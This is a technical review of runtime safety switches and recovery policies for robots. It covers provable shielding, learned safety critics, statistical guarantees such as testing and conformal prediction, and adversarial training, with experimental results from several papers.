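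Reachability analysis can certify regions of any shape. It takes a whole box of starting states and calculates a "tube" that must contain every path the system could take from that box under the recovery policy. The tube may also include states the system would never reach. The box passes if the tube contains no violations and ends inside a set that engineers have already proved invariant.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction*, the task is to keep a delivery robot within 1 m of its path on a pavement. The analysis uses two state variables, distance from the path and error in heading. A Lyapunov-style calculation first gives a small invariant ellipse around the path. The computer then follows boxes of states for 3.5 seconds each. It splits any box that fails into smaller ones and tries again, up to a set limit. The boxes that pass cover a much larger region than the ellipse. The computer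 repeats this for different ranges of path curvature, because a robot that can recover on a gentle bend may not be able to on a sharp one.

This took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop, and there were 24 candidate controllers. It is slow partly because a simple shape never fits a curved set of states exactly, so each step adds some states that the robot cannot reach, and the excess builds up unless the boxes are small. The number of boxes can also grow exponentially with the number of variables. If every extra variable multiplied the work by ten, a check that takes 100 minutes with two variables would take a week with four and almost two years with six. Splitting only the boxes that fail helps, but Bastani reports that many methods for proving safety in advance can handle only a few dimensions.

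To test the switch, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* reversed the primary policy's steering for three seconds. In 4,000 simulated runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m from the path. The simulator used the same equations as the proof, so the result mainly confirms that the switch works as designed. On the physical robot, the same one-step prediction failed to prevent violations. Having two recovery controllers to choose from also let the switch take over slightly later, at an average of 0.44 m from the path, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m for each controller alone.

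### Checking one state at a time

Both methods certify a whole region in advance, although the system will visit only a tiny part of it. Bastani's alternative, model predictive shielding, checks states one at a time while the system runs.

At each step, the switch simulates the primary policy's proposed action to find the next state, then simulates the recovery policy from there for up to *N* steps. If the simulated system reaches a proven invariant set without a violation, the switch allows the action. If the simulation hits a violation or runs out of steps, the switch blocks the action and the recovery policy controls the real system instead. Auto GCAS uses a similar forecast to decide when to pull up, but its forecast doesn't have to end in a proven invariant set.

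The proven set is essential because a simulation can only cover a limited time. A robot that hasn't fallen over after 100 simulated steps might fall on the next one. If it has reached a state from which a controller is proven to keep it upright forever, no further simulation is needed. These sets usually surround a state of rest, such as a car standing still, a walking robot standing upright or a quadcopter hovering.

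The number of simulated steps grows with *N* but doesn't grow exponentially with the number of variables. The switch can also work in places nobody considered when writing the proof, since it only needs the obstacles' current positions.

Bastani divides the recovery policy into two parts. The first brings the system close to a state of rest. The second, a linear controller with a Lyapunov-style proof, keeps it there. The first part needs no proof in advance, because the switch simulates it from the exact state in which it might have to act, so it can even be a neural network. If it performs badly, the switch blocks the main policy's actions more often, but the guarantee still holds.

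Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart with a pole balanced on top. The cart was supposed to move to the right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of vertical. The primary policy and the first part of the recovery policy were both small neural networks trained on runs of 200 steps. In tests of that length, the pole always stayed within its limit, even without the switch. Adding the switch reduced the distance the cart travelled, with no visible gain in safety.

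Bastani then extended the runs to 1,000 steps. The primary policy alone still got far, but the pole was almost never within its limit. With the switch and the recovery policy, the pole stayed within its limit 100% of the time. A third version had only the linear controller as its recovery policy. It was equally safe but covered the least distance, because the switch kept the cart in the small region that the controller could stabilise.

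The perfect safety score is less informative than it looks because the simulated cart obeyed the same equations that the switch used. Even with this match, the guarantee didn't strictly apply, because the sum-of-squares proof needs polynomials and Bastani replaced the cart's equations with a polynomial approximation. He acknowledges that using such an approximation loses the theoretical guarantee but argues that it is accurate enough for safety to hold in practice.

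### Better recoveries under the same proof

A recovery policy that only brakes can prevent a robot from doing its job. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated robots that had to pass through a gap in a rotating wall. Whenever a robot tried, the switch gave control to the recovery policy, which pushed the robot back out. By the end of training, most robots still couldn't get past the first wall.

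One solution is to have a planner search for a better action after the switch refuses the primary policy's. The planner looks five steps ahead for a sequence of actions that makes progress on the task and keeps the robot in states from which simple braking would still work. If it finds none, the robot brakes. The induction still holds because it allows any action that leads to a recoverable state, whether that action comes from the primary policy or an unverified planner. The simple policy can therefore justify the guarantee even if it rarely acts.

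Banerjee and colleagues compared the two designs on eight tasks with moving obstacles. In their results table, the switch rejected the primary policy's action an average of 21 times per episode with the planner and 90 times without it. (Their text gives 25 and 124 instead.) Rewards were also higher with the planner on seven of the eight tasks and tied on the other.

For these two designs, Banerjee and colleagues report how often the switch intervened but not how many violations occurred, since they regard safety as proved. They count violations only for three learning methods without such a guarantee. Counting them for all the methods would have been a useful test of the software, because a programming error could cause a violation even if the theorem is right.

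Some newer work starts from an existing proof. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) assumes a linear recovery policy and its invariant set are already available, and uses them to protect a learned primary policy. Anyone using this method on a new machine has to find the policy and the set first.

### What the proof takes as given

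All these proofs are about a control law acting on a mathematical model. If the proof is correct, a violation can happen only when one of its assumptions is false. Hence

P(violation) ≤ P(at least one assumption fails).

The proof's assumptions concern the dynamics, the estimate of the current state, the timing, the code and the safety requirement. If each of these five assumptions fails on at most one mission in 10,000, the chance of a violation is at most 5 in 10,000, whether or not the failures are independent. The figure of one in 10,000 has to come from testing or experience, not from the proof.

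Engineers can replace some assumptions with weaker ones by adding a margin. In the case of the braking car, suppose that the speedometer may read up to 0.5 m/s too low, that the distance sensor may read up to 1 m too high, and that the brakes take 0.2 s to respond. The distance that the switch must require grows with each allowance:

| What the proof allows for, when the speedometer reads 20 m/s | Distance required |
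|---|---|
| Immediate braking at 6 m/s² | 33.3 m |
| The above, after 0.1 s of acceleration at 3 m/s² | 36.4 m |
| The above, with errors in measured speed and distance | 39.1 m |
| The above, with a 0.2 s delay before the brakes respond | 43.3 m |

The last version is valid in more situations than the first, but the switch has to take control ten metres earlier. The proof still relies on the stated limits, so it no longer applies if the brakes take 0.5 s to respond.

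The assumed braking of 6 m/s² is part of the dynamics, and it may be wrong on a wet road. Bastani assumes the dynamics are known and contain no randomness, and Banerjee and colleagues list the need for a perfect deterministic model as a limitation. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to systems with random behaviour, but the proof then depends on assumptions about the randomness.

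A switch can also apply a correct proof to the wrong state. Bastani assumes that the robot perceives obstacles accurately. The pavement robot determines which certified region applies by estimating how sharply its path bends, which it does by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path. Noise can cause unneeded takeovers if the robot fits only a few points. Fitting many points can make it underestimate a sharp bend, and the switch may then rely on a recovery that the proof doesn't cover.

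Timing matters because the system keeps moving while the computer calculates. The proofs for the regions in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* assume a controller that adjusts its commands continuously, but the real one holds each command for 50 milliseconds. In 81,749 decisions on the physical robot, the switch took at most 4.13 milliseconds. That is reassuring, but the switch could take longer in other cases, and a formal timing analysis remains future work. The planner of Banerjee and colleagues took an average of 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code, during which a car at 20 m/s would travel 8 m.

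The computer must also run the recovery policy and the switch as the mathematics describes them. A proof about the matrix *K* does not rule out that somebody typed one of its entries incorrectly, or that the primary policy will crash a computer that both policies share. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of fault tolerance in computer-controlled physical systems, describes BlueBox, a design that runs a formally verified safety controller on isolated hardware.

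Separate hardware does not protect against an input that can crash both controllers. Another design in the review, BFT++, therefore gives the backup each sensor input slightly after the primary controller receives it. If an input crashes the primary controller, the backup can discard that input before processing it. Because of the delay, the backup works with slightly old information, which a timing analysis must account for.

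The remaining assumption is that the safety requirement covers all the harm that matters. The pavement robot's requirement is to stay within 1 m of its path, so the proof would still hold if the robot ran into a pedestrian standing on that path. Similarly, in a proof that a car can always stop before it hits anything, a stopped car counts as safe, even on a railway crossing.

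## How do learned recovery policies fail in experiments?

The proofs in the previous section start from equations with a handful of variables. Nobody has such equations for a robot arm that uses a camera to pull a block out of a pile. The arm's input is thousands of pixels, and whether the pile topples depends on how the blocks touch and slide. Legged robots have a dozen joints, and their feet hit the ground abruptly. Reachability analysis takes far too long with so many variables. According to *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026), a well-known neural alternative can handle more variables but needs smooth equations, which legged robots don't have. Researchers therefore train recovery policies on recorded data or by trial and error in a simulator.

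Recovery in such tasks can also be programmed. *Recova* (2026) combines a learned robot policy with recovery programs, which take over when the policy runs out of time or stops making progress. On a simulated benchmark, the combination completed 78.8% of tasks on average, 7.1 percentage points more than the strongest alternative. The 78.8% includes tasks the learned policy finished without help, so it isn't the success rate of the recovery programs.

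### One critic for the switch and the recovery policy

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a primary policy, a recovery policy and a safety critic, which is a learned function that estimates how likely a future violation is from a given state and action. Their critic *Q* should satisfy

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here *c* is 1 if the state *s* is a violation and 0 otherwise, *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action, and E is the average over what might happen next. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant violations count for less. Training adjusts a neural network until its output for each recorded step is close to the right-hand side. A crash gets the value 1, the step before it about γ, and the step before that about γ², so the estimated risk spreads backwards along the recorded path.

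If the primary policy proposes an action with *Q* at or below a threshold ε, the switch lets it go ahead. Otherwise, the recovery policy, which is trained to minimize *Q*, chooses the action. In one version, a network outputs the recovery action directly. Another version uses a learned dynamics model to plan several steps ahead and picks the action sequence with the lowest predicted *Q*.

The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded violations, so the robot doesn't have to cause all of them itself. For the task with the blocks, the recordings covered 20,000 steps, 363 of which contained a violation. The critic and the recovery policy then keep learning while the primary policy practises its task.

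Thananjeyan and colleagues state that switching to the recovery policy protects the robot if the critic is correct and the recovery policy's actions lower the critic's value, *Q*. An error in the critic can make both the switch and the recovery policy fail. If the critic wrongly rates a narrow gap between two blocks as safe, the switch lets the primary policy move the arm into the gap. If the recovery policy takes over nearby, it may also steer toward the gap, because it was trained to favour actions the critic rated as safe. Checking that the recovery policy lowers *Q* would not reveal the error.

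Newer systems still have this dependence. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), a robot hand turns objects in its grasp, and a single learned value function determines both when to intervene and which fallback action to take.

The critic is also partly circular, because it estimates the risk of the combined system, including future takeovers, and those takeovers depend on the critic. Fontanari and colleagues criticise the same circularity in SQRL, the earlier method that the training equation comes from, and note that SQRL's developers found its critic too pessimistic early in training.

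Even with a perfectly trained critic, the switch to the recovery policy could happen too late because the critic discounts future violations. For the block task, the version without planning used γ = 0.75 and ε = 0.25. If an action makes a violation certain five steps later, its *Q* is 0.75⁵, or about 0.24, so the action is allowed. With four steps left, *Q* is 0.32 and the recovery policy takes over, but it can no longer prevent the violation. In the maze task, where γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.15, a certain violation triggers a takeover only once it is two steps away. A larger γ would give earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that raising it too far spread high risk values over so many states that the critic could hardly distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

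### Who was in control when things went wrong

The simulated experiments covered six tasks, training the method 10 times on each with different random seeds. In three tasks, a point moves past obstacles or through a maze. In a fourth, the policy has to get through a maze using only camera images. In the other two, an arm has to extract a red block without toppling any blocks, and one of these adds a second arm that moves back and forth through the workspace. In the main physical experiment, which used three seeds, a da Vinci surgical robot had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching printed obstacles.

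The main score is the number of task successes during training divided by the number of violations, after adding 1 to each. In simulation, the recovery method scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best of five existing methods. On the physical robot, it scored three times as high as the better of two alternatives, one of which ignored safety. A higher score can come from more successes or fewer violations, so it doesn't measure safety alone.

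The paper's supplement gives the share of violations that happened while the recovery policy was in control:

| Task | Recovery policy without planning | Recovery policy with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from camera images | 72% | 58% |
| Block extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Block extraction with a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Physical robot | 0% | Not tested |

(The two remaining navigation tasks produced almost no violations, and the published table and its caption disagree about them.)

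It is tempting to read the 95% as a failure rate, but it says nothing about how many takeovers succeeded. Let *m* be the share of dangerous situations that the switch misses, and *f* the share of takeovers in the rest that end in a violation. Leaving aside unneeded takeovers, the recovery policy is in control for

(1 − m)f / (m + (1 − m)f)

of all violations. If this equals 95%, then *f* is about 2% when the switch misses one dangerous situation in 1,000, 19% when it misses one in 100, and 100% when it misses one in 20. The same table entry could therefore describe an excellent recovery policy or a useless one. To find out which, someone would have to count the takeovers and record how each one ended, and Thananjeyan and colleagues don't report those counts.

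A high share of violations attributed to the recovery policy doesn't show that it made a mistake. If the critic triggers the switch too late, the violation still counts against the recovery policy because it was in control at the time. These cases are part of *u*, the probability from the discussion of simple backups that the primary policy leaves the recoverable set before the switch acts. Researchers could identify them by replaying each failed takeover and handing over a few steps earlier. If the recovery policy then succeeds, the switch was late.

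Thananjeyan and colleagues find the high shares encouraging because the critic could alert a human supervisor in tasks where recovery is hard to learn. This would help if the recovery policy is the weak part, but the supervisor couldn't do much either if the alarm comes four steps before an unavoidable collision.

On the physical robot, every violation happened while the primary policy was in control, so the switch did not trigger for any of them. These violations don't show whether the recovery policy was any good, because it may have rescued the robot many times or rarely have been given control.

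In simulation, a smaller share of failures happened under the recovery policy in the task with the moving arm. Thananjeyan and colleagues interpret this as a more even mix of missed alarms and failed recoveries. In that task, the share was 27% for the version with planning and 55% for the version without it. Either a better recovery policy or a switch that misses more dangers would produce that difference.

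### A running robot that stops colliding

In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that lets a 12 kg four-legged robot run between obstacles at up to 3.1 m/s. The primary policy makes the robot run towards a goal as fast as it can. The recovery policy has the narrower job of matching a commanded velocity as quickly as possible, and it may let the robot's knees touch the ground to help it slow down.

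Their critic learned from 200,000 simulated episodes of the primary policy to predict whether that policy will reach the goal without a collision. If it predicts failure, the robot searches for a velocity that the critic rates as safe and that brings it closer to the goal, and the recovery policy carries out the command. Auto GCAS instead predicts whether the recovery manoeuvre would still work. Their method assumes that the recovery policy will closely follow its commands, so the critic's prediction doesn't show when the robot can't slow down quickly enough.

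The main test placed eight obstacles in a 5.5 by 4 metre rectangle and ran 10,000 random episodes for each of three trained versions. The primary policy alone collided in 21.7% of episodes. Adding the recovery policy cut collisions to 5.7%, but the robot ran out of time in 15.2% of episodes, up from 1.0%. It reached the goal about as often as before, in 79.1% of episodes compared with 77.3%. Most of the avoided collisions seem to have become timeouts. This is safer for this robot, but some of these runs would count as failed recoveries in a task where standing still is dangerous.

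The remaining 5.7% combines missed alarms, late alarms and failed manoeuvres, but another experiment shows how much depended on the critic. At first, the critic's training data marked a collision as a sudden event, and the complete system collided in 14.7% of episodes. The rate fell to 5.7% when He and colleagues instead gave the last ten steps up to each collision gradually rising danger values. The recovery policy's own training never used these labels, so the extra collisions under the sudden labels came from the critic switching at the wrong times or selecting the wrong velocities.

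Changing the threshold had much less effect, and collisions stayed between 4.3% and 5.8% over the range tested. A more cautious threshold can't do much about an obstacle if the critic's value for it is well within the safe range.

The physical robot succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 runs at each of three test sites. Its only collision in a dim corridor happened because a network that estimates distances from camera images failed to detect an object. The primary policy and the critic both use those distances, so the error affected both. He and colleagues trained the critic only with stationary obstacles, and they warn that the robot may not escape something that moves faster than the robot can under the recovery policy.

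### The same recovery policy with a better switch

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) came closer to separating the switch's failures from the recovery policy's. A robot arm learned to plug a USB connector into a slot without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas around a motherboard. The recovery policy learned beforehand from 200 recoveries in which a person guided the arm away from a near failure. It then stayed fixed while the primary policy practised on the real arm for three three-hour sessions per method.

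Their critic estimates the risk of a violation and also how well its training data support that estimate. The switch triggers a takeover if the risk is high or if the support is thin. They compared it with an ordinary critic like the one in Recovery RL and used the same recovery policy for both:

| Switch | Unsafe events per session | Success of the final primary policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (primary policy alone) | 56 | 71% |
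| Ordinary critic, risk only | 35 | 68% |
| New critic, risk only | 32 | 66% |
| New critic, risk or thin support | 15 | 83% |

With the ordinary critic, more than half of the remaining unsafe events were probably due to when the recovery policy took over rather than to the policy itself, since the same policy could prevent them when it took over at better times. The comparison doesn't fully isolate timing, because the switch also affects what the primary policy learns, and a better primary policy enters fewer dangerous situations.

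The benefit was much smaller in a simulated task in which the arm put a square nut on a peg, where unsafe events fell only from 358 to 310. Even in familiar conditions, the new critic failed to detect about a third of the unsafe runs in this task, so the recovery policy may not have taken over in time in many of the remaining events.

The critic detected fewer unsafe runs in unfamiliar conditions. In the USB task, it detected 82% of them under conditions like those in training, but 57% after Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and rearranged the cable. Its performance dropped even though it was designed to detect when it had little data. It still did better than the alternatives overall.

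As in Recovery RL, the recovery policy's reward comes from the critic. Training also penalises the policy for departing from the human demonstrations, which limits how much an error in the critic can distort its behaviour. Shithil and Liu claim no guarantee against violations. They count unsafe events and interventions but don't report what fraction of takeovers succeeded.

### Success after something has gone wrong

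Direct measurements of recovery are easier to find for robots that have to correct their own mistakes without a separate recovery policy, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues. In *FailPoint-X*, a policy trained on both human takeovers and ordinary demonstrations recovered in 45.3% of trials on the benchmark's first three levels. A policy trained on takeovers alone recovered more often.

*LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) gives some reasons why recovery rates in such tests are low. After a failed grasp, objects may have moved and the arm may be in an awkward position. The robot can often recover from a mild failure by trying again. After a severe one, it may have to put an object back or untangle its own arm before it can resume the original task. Training only on successful runs gives a policy few examples of these corrections.

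The loss of ordinary performance in *FailPoint-X*, described earlier, was larger under a stricter time limit. The original policy succeeded in 33.6% of trials, the policy trained only on takeovers in 0.4%, and the policy trained on the mixture in 2.7%. This supports using two policies, since a separate recovery policy can be bad at the task as long as it can make the situation safe. But a false alarm puts the recovery policy in control in an ordinary state, where it may have little experience if it was trained only for recovery. These experiments measured task success, so they don't show whether it would be dangerous there.

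### When the primary policy changes

A learned recovery policy depends on its training data, and the primary policy determines the states in which it takes over. If engineers retrain the primary policy to make a robot run faster, the recovery policy will take over at higher speeds, perhaps with the robot leaning further into its turns. If its training included no such states, its old success rate is weak evidence of how well it will do.

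Engineers can prepare for changes to the primary policy by training the recovery policy on a wider range of states than it currently needs. Tairan He and colleagues started the recovery policy's training runs at forward speeds of up to 5.5 m/s, although their primary policy peaked at about 4 m/s in simulation, and with the robot tilted by up to 30 degrees. This range can accommodate a somewhat faster primary policy. Their critic is less adaptable because it predicts the failures of one particular primary policy, and retraining that policy can make those predictions wrong.

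Another test paired the system with a different primary policy, one whose training had penalised collisions more directly. Adding the critic and recovery policy reduced collisions from 9.1% to 2.8% of episodes, but the success rate also fell, from 77.4% to 70.5%. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the whole system transfers unless the critic was still the one trained on the original policy, which is unclear from the description of the test.

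Learning robots test recovery policies under more gradual change, since their primary policies change throughout training. Thananjeyan and colleagues froze the critic and recovery policy after the initial training on recorded data. In the block task, this hurt performance much less than skipping the initial training did. In the USB task, the frozen recovery policy and critic remained useful for three hours while the primary policy improved. Neither experiment compared the success rates of early and late takeovers, so a gradual decline could have gone unnoticed.

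If the critic and recovery policy keep learning, they can lose old skills. Once the primary policy stops driving into walls, it produces no new data about them, and the recovery policy may forget how to handle them. To prevent this, the system in *FAITH* (2026) keeps old records of violations and near misses in the training data.

Changing the recovery policy can also cause problems. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), primary policies learn with a finished critic and fallback policy and adapt their behaviour to avoid unnecessary interventions. The paper calls it critical to use the same safety filter in training and deployment. A primary policy that has learned to rely on one recovery policy may take different risks from one trained alone, so the pair needs new tests if the recovery policy is replaced, even with one that seems better.

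*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of a fixed recovery policy with several primary policies. It fine-tuned a small language model to monitor and correct other language models that steered a simulated car using text descriptions of the road. The same trained model was used with three models of different sizes, and with each it achieved the highest success rate of the safeguards compared. When it drove entire routes itself, it failed in 18.8% of runs, against 13.2% for a version with access to the car's exact state. These runs began from ordinary starting positions, so the figures are not failure rates per takeover. In a shopping test that required keeping a cart under $50, it succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, but so did a much larger general-purpose model without this training. The monitor overestimated the recovery policy, flagging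 only 56% of the driving actions from which the policy would go on to fail. Pandya and colleagues also paired a recovery policy that completed 81.9% of routes by itself with a monitor that only predicted whether the next action would cause a crash. The pair did little better than the unprotected models, because the monitor often flagged danger too late for any recovery.

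## What guarantees can a learned recovery policy be given?

Anyone who wants to rely on a recovery policy needs a claim about future takeovers as well as the trial results in the previous section, and researchers use the word "guarantee" for very different claims. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, offer an "execution guarantee" for robot arms that learned a task from demonstrations. They identify positions from which the arm's camera can see the target and the policy's vision network recognises it, and a recovery controller keeps the arm among those positions. The guarantee is that the policy will perform at its highest success rate. On a real robot, one policy succeeded in 55% to 62% of trials without the recovery controller and in 85% to 87% with it. The policy therefore still failed about one time in seven with the guarantee, which covers only whether the arm finishes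 the task and not whether it causes harm.

It therefore matters what a guarantee rules out, from which states, and under which assumptions. From weakest to strongest, the main options are:

| Method | Guarantee | States covered | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The failure rate is below a limit, with a stated confidence | Takeover states like those in the trials, on average | The trials are independent and resemble real takeovers |
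| Conformal prediction | A prediction's error stays within a margin in a stated share of cases | Cases like those used to set the margin, on average | The old and new cases are interchangeable |
| Checking each plan at run time | No violation while the system follows a checked plan | The states the system actually visits | The model, the limits on disturbances and the checking software are right |
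| Verifying the recovery policy itself | No violation from anywhere in a region | Every state in the region | The same, for the whole region |

Adversarial training, which trains a recovery policy against a learned opponent, gives no guarantee by itself, but it can produce a policy whose plans pass the stricter checks more often.

### Testing

If a recovery policy fails in a share *p* of takeovers, the probability that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, this is about 5%. So after 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the policy fails in at most 1 in 1,000 takeovers. In general, *n* failure-free trials give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate.

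A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000. Engineers would then need about 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring the bound back to 1 in 1,000.

Starting trials in takeover states is much more efficient than running whole missions. If the recovery policy takes over once in 1,000 missions, 3,000 natural takeovers require about three million missions. A simulator can save the states where takeovers happened and restart from them.

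The bound holds only if takeover states are drawn from the same distribution as in the trials. Suppose a policy never fails in easy takeovers but fails in 5% of hard ones, and 1% of the trials are hard. Its failure rate in the trials is then 1 in 2,000, and it has a 22% chance of completing all 3,000 without a failure. If a new primary policy makes 20% of takeovers hard, the failure rate rises to 1 in 100, ten times the bound.

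Trials that share important conditions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. If a walking robot's recovery depends mostly on the floor, 3,000 takeovers in 30 buildings are closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000.

Testing cannot establish very low failure rates because the number of trials needed grows in inverse proportion to the rate. To show a failure rate of one in a billion takeovers, engineers would need three billion trials without a failure, which would take about 5,700 years at one minute each. Simulators can run many trials at once, but the result then applies only to simulated takeovers. Engineers would also have to restart the count whenever they retrained the recovery policy.

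### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin for future ones. For example, a critic might predict how much clearance a robot will keep from the nearest obstacle during a recovery. Engineers run nine recoveries and record how far the critic overestimated the clearance each time: 2, 5, 7, 10, 12, 15, 21, 26 and 40 cm. If the next recovery is interchangeable with these nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it has a one in ten chance of being the largest. The critic will therefore overestimate the next clearance by at most 40 cm with 90% probability, so the switch can subtract 40 cm from the critic's prediction.

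This needs no model of the robot and works for any critic, although a badly trained one gets a large margin. The assumption is called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probability.

The 90% is an average over all recoveries. If nine in ten recoveries are easy, the guarantee holds even when the critic's error stays within the margin in all of those but exceeds it in every hard recovery. Using the margin can also break the assumption behind it, because a switch that acts earlier hands over different states from those in the nine recoveries.

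Like testing, conformal prediction needs a lot of data to support a strong guarantee. Engineers need at least 999 recorded recoveries to set a margin that the next error has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding. But this probability is an average over all the sets of 999 they might have collected. To be 95% confident that the margin from their particular set meets the 1 in 1,000 limit, they need about 3,000 recoveries.

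If the only thing recorded is whether each run was safe, the conformal calculation leads to the usual formula for testing with failures. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, uses it in this form. Let *k* be the number of failures in *N* trials and β the accepted probability of a wrong conclusion. The upper bound on the failure rate is the value of ε for which

Σ C(*N*, *i*) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β, summing from *i* = 0 to *k*.

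Here C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* trials out of *N*. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing at most *k* failures if the true failure rate is ε. With *k* = 0 and β = 0.05, the formula gives the 3/*n* rule.

Hu applied it to a simulated car that meets a person crossing the road. The car isn't told whether the person is walking or riding a Segway, or where they are going, so it updates its probabilities as the person moves. Once a possibility becomes unlikely enough, the car's safety filter stops preparing for it. This makes the car less overly cautious, but leaves it unprepared if the possibility it ruled out is true. The simulated person followed a policy that was trained to exploit the car and learned to move in ways that kept the car uncertain.

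The car failed in 438 of 20,000 ten-second encounters by hitting the person or leaving the road. With β set to 1 in 100,000, these results certify a safe rate of at least 97.34%. In 475 encounters, the car's inference was wrong because the person made a movement that the filter had ruled out. The car failed in 338 of these (71%) and in about 0.5% of the rest.

Hu then trained a classifier to predict at the start of an encounter whether the inference would go wrong. Of 20,000 encounters that the classifier accepted, 107 ended in failure, which certifies a safe rate of at least 99.21%. In a separate test, the classifier rejected 4.67% of starting states. The car would then have to hand over to a human driver or a more cautious filter, and the 99.21% doesn't cover what happens after the handover.

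Both percentages describe the whole system from the start of an encounter, not how often a recovery policy succeeds once it takes over. They apply only to that one simulated person. Hu expects less hostile people to cause fewer failures, which is plausible, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### A margin that adapts during operation

Each state in a single drive depends on the one before, so the states are not interchangeable. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) therefore introduces Adaptive Conformal Filtering, which adjusts the margin while the system runs. The critic predicts how safe the primary policy's next action will be, then makes a better-informed estimate one step later from the new camera image. If the first prediction overestimated safety by more than the current margin, the step counts as an error.

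The designer chooses a target error rate α, and the method keeps a working rate α*ₜ* that determines the margin. A lower working rate means a wider margin. After each step,

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + λ(α − err*ₜ*),

where err*ₜ* is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and λ controls how fast the margin adapts. In one experiment, α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05. Each error therefore lowered the working rate by 0.04, and each step without an error raised it by 0.01. One error cancels out four good steps, so in the long run one step in five is an error.

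This holds even if the critic is poor and conditions keep changing, but only in the long run. If the working rate starts at 0.2, the theorem allows errors on up to 37% of the first 100 steps and about 22% of the first 1,000. A robot may need rescuing well before the average error rate settles, and under the theorem the errors could still fall on the most dangerous steps.

Also, the errors it counts are disagreements between the critic's prediction and its own later estimate, not collisions. If the critic overrates the same narrow gap at both steps, there is no error to count and the margin doesn't widen. Huriot and colleagues' method decides when the recovery policy is probably the better choice, but they state that it does not certify that policy.

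One test of the method used a simulated car that had to reach goals using camera images. In runs of 1,000 steps with a fixed threshold, the car was in states the critic rated as unsafe on an average of 140 steps. With the adaptive margin and α = 0.1, this fell to 20 steps, although the recovery policy was in control for only slightly longer (463 steps instead of 435). The improvement is less certain than it looks because the learned critic was also used to measure which steps were unsafe. With either switch, the car reached only about one goal per run, compared with six for the primary policy alone.

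### Training against a worst-case opponent

Statistical guarantees cover typical cases, but a recovery policy may meet rare, unusually bad conditions. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) trains the recovery policy in a simulator against a learned opponent that tries to cause a violation. The opponent controls a disturbance, such as a push or an error in the simulator's equations, and designers limit how large the disturbance can be.

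Both sides play for the value

V(*x*) = max*ᵤ* min*_d* min{*g*(*x*), V(*f*(*x*, *u*, *d*))}.

Here *g*(*x*) is the safety margin in state *x*, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle, and is negative when there is a violation. The function *f* gives the next state after the robot's action *u* and the disturbance *d*. V(*x*) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have, starting from *x*, if it acts as well as possible against the worst possible disturbances. If V(*x*) is zero or more, at least one policy can prevent every violation from *x* onwards, whatever disturbances occur within the limits.

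Grid calculations can solve this equation for up to about five or six state variables. For larger systems, neural networks approximate the critic, the recovery policy and the opponent. Hsu and colleagues update the opponent more often than the recovery policy so that it can exploit each version's weaknesses. They also keep successful opponents from earlier in training, since a policy trained against only the latest opponent may lose the ability to beat earlier ones.

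The usual alternative is to train with random disturbances, but these are unlikely to include the worst combination when there are many ways to disturb the robot. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches by pulling on a four-legged robot. From one direction, a recovery policy trained with random disturbances withstood only 43 newtons (N), less than the 50 N used in training. The policy trained against an opponent withstood at least 100 N from every direction tested.

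The learned opponent may still miss the worst disturbance. Hsu and colleagues checked this on a simulated car with five state variables, for which they could compute a near-exact solution on a grid of 91 million cells. Their recovery policy failed when started from 10.4% of the states that the best possible policy could have handled. Testing the recovery policy against the learned opponent instead of the true worst case made 12% of the states in which it could fail appear safe.

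There is little theory about what such training produces. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that its version of the training converges locally. Roughly, if training starts close enough to a point where neither side can gain from small changes, it will end there. *Turning Safety into Competence* uses this method to train the fallback policy for legged robots with 12 joints and 62 observed quantities. But the proof only concerns where training ends up and puts no limit on how often the resulting policy fails.

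### Simulated matches and safe tubes

Both groups therefore add a check while the robot is running. A gameplay filter simulates the proposed action and the recovery after it, as model predictive shielding does, but with the learned opponent attacking throughout. It allows the action only if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without falling. The reasoning is that a policy that beats the strongest opponent will also beat all others, so one simulation is enough.

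On a real four-legged robot with 36 state variables, Nguyen and colleagues compared this switch with one that relies on the critic's value:

| Switch | Tugs withstood | Tugs of up to about 55 N withstood | Runs without a fall, with tugs | Runs without a fall, on rough ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 16 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Critic's value | 22 of 28 | 10 of 15 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
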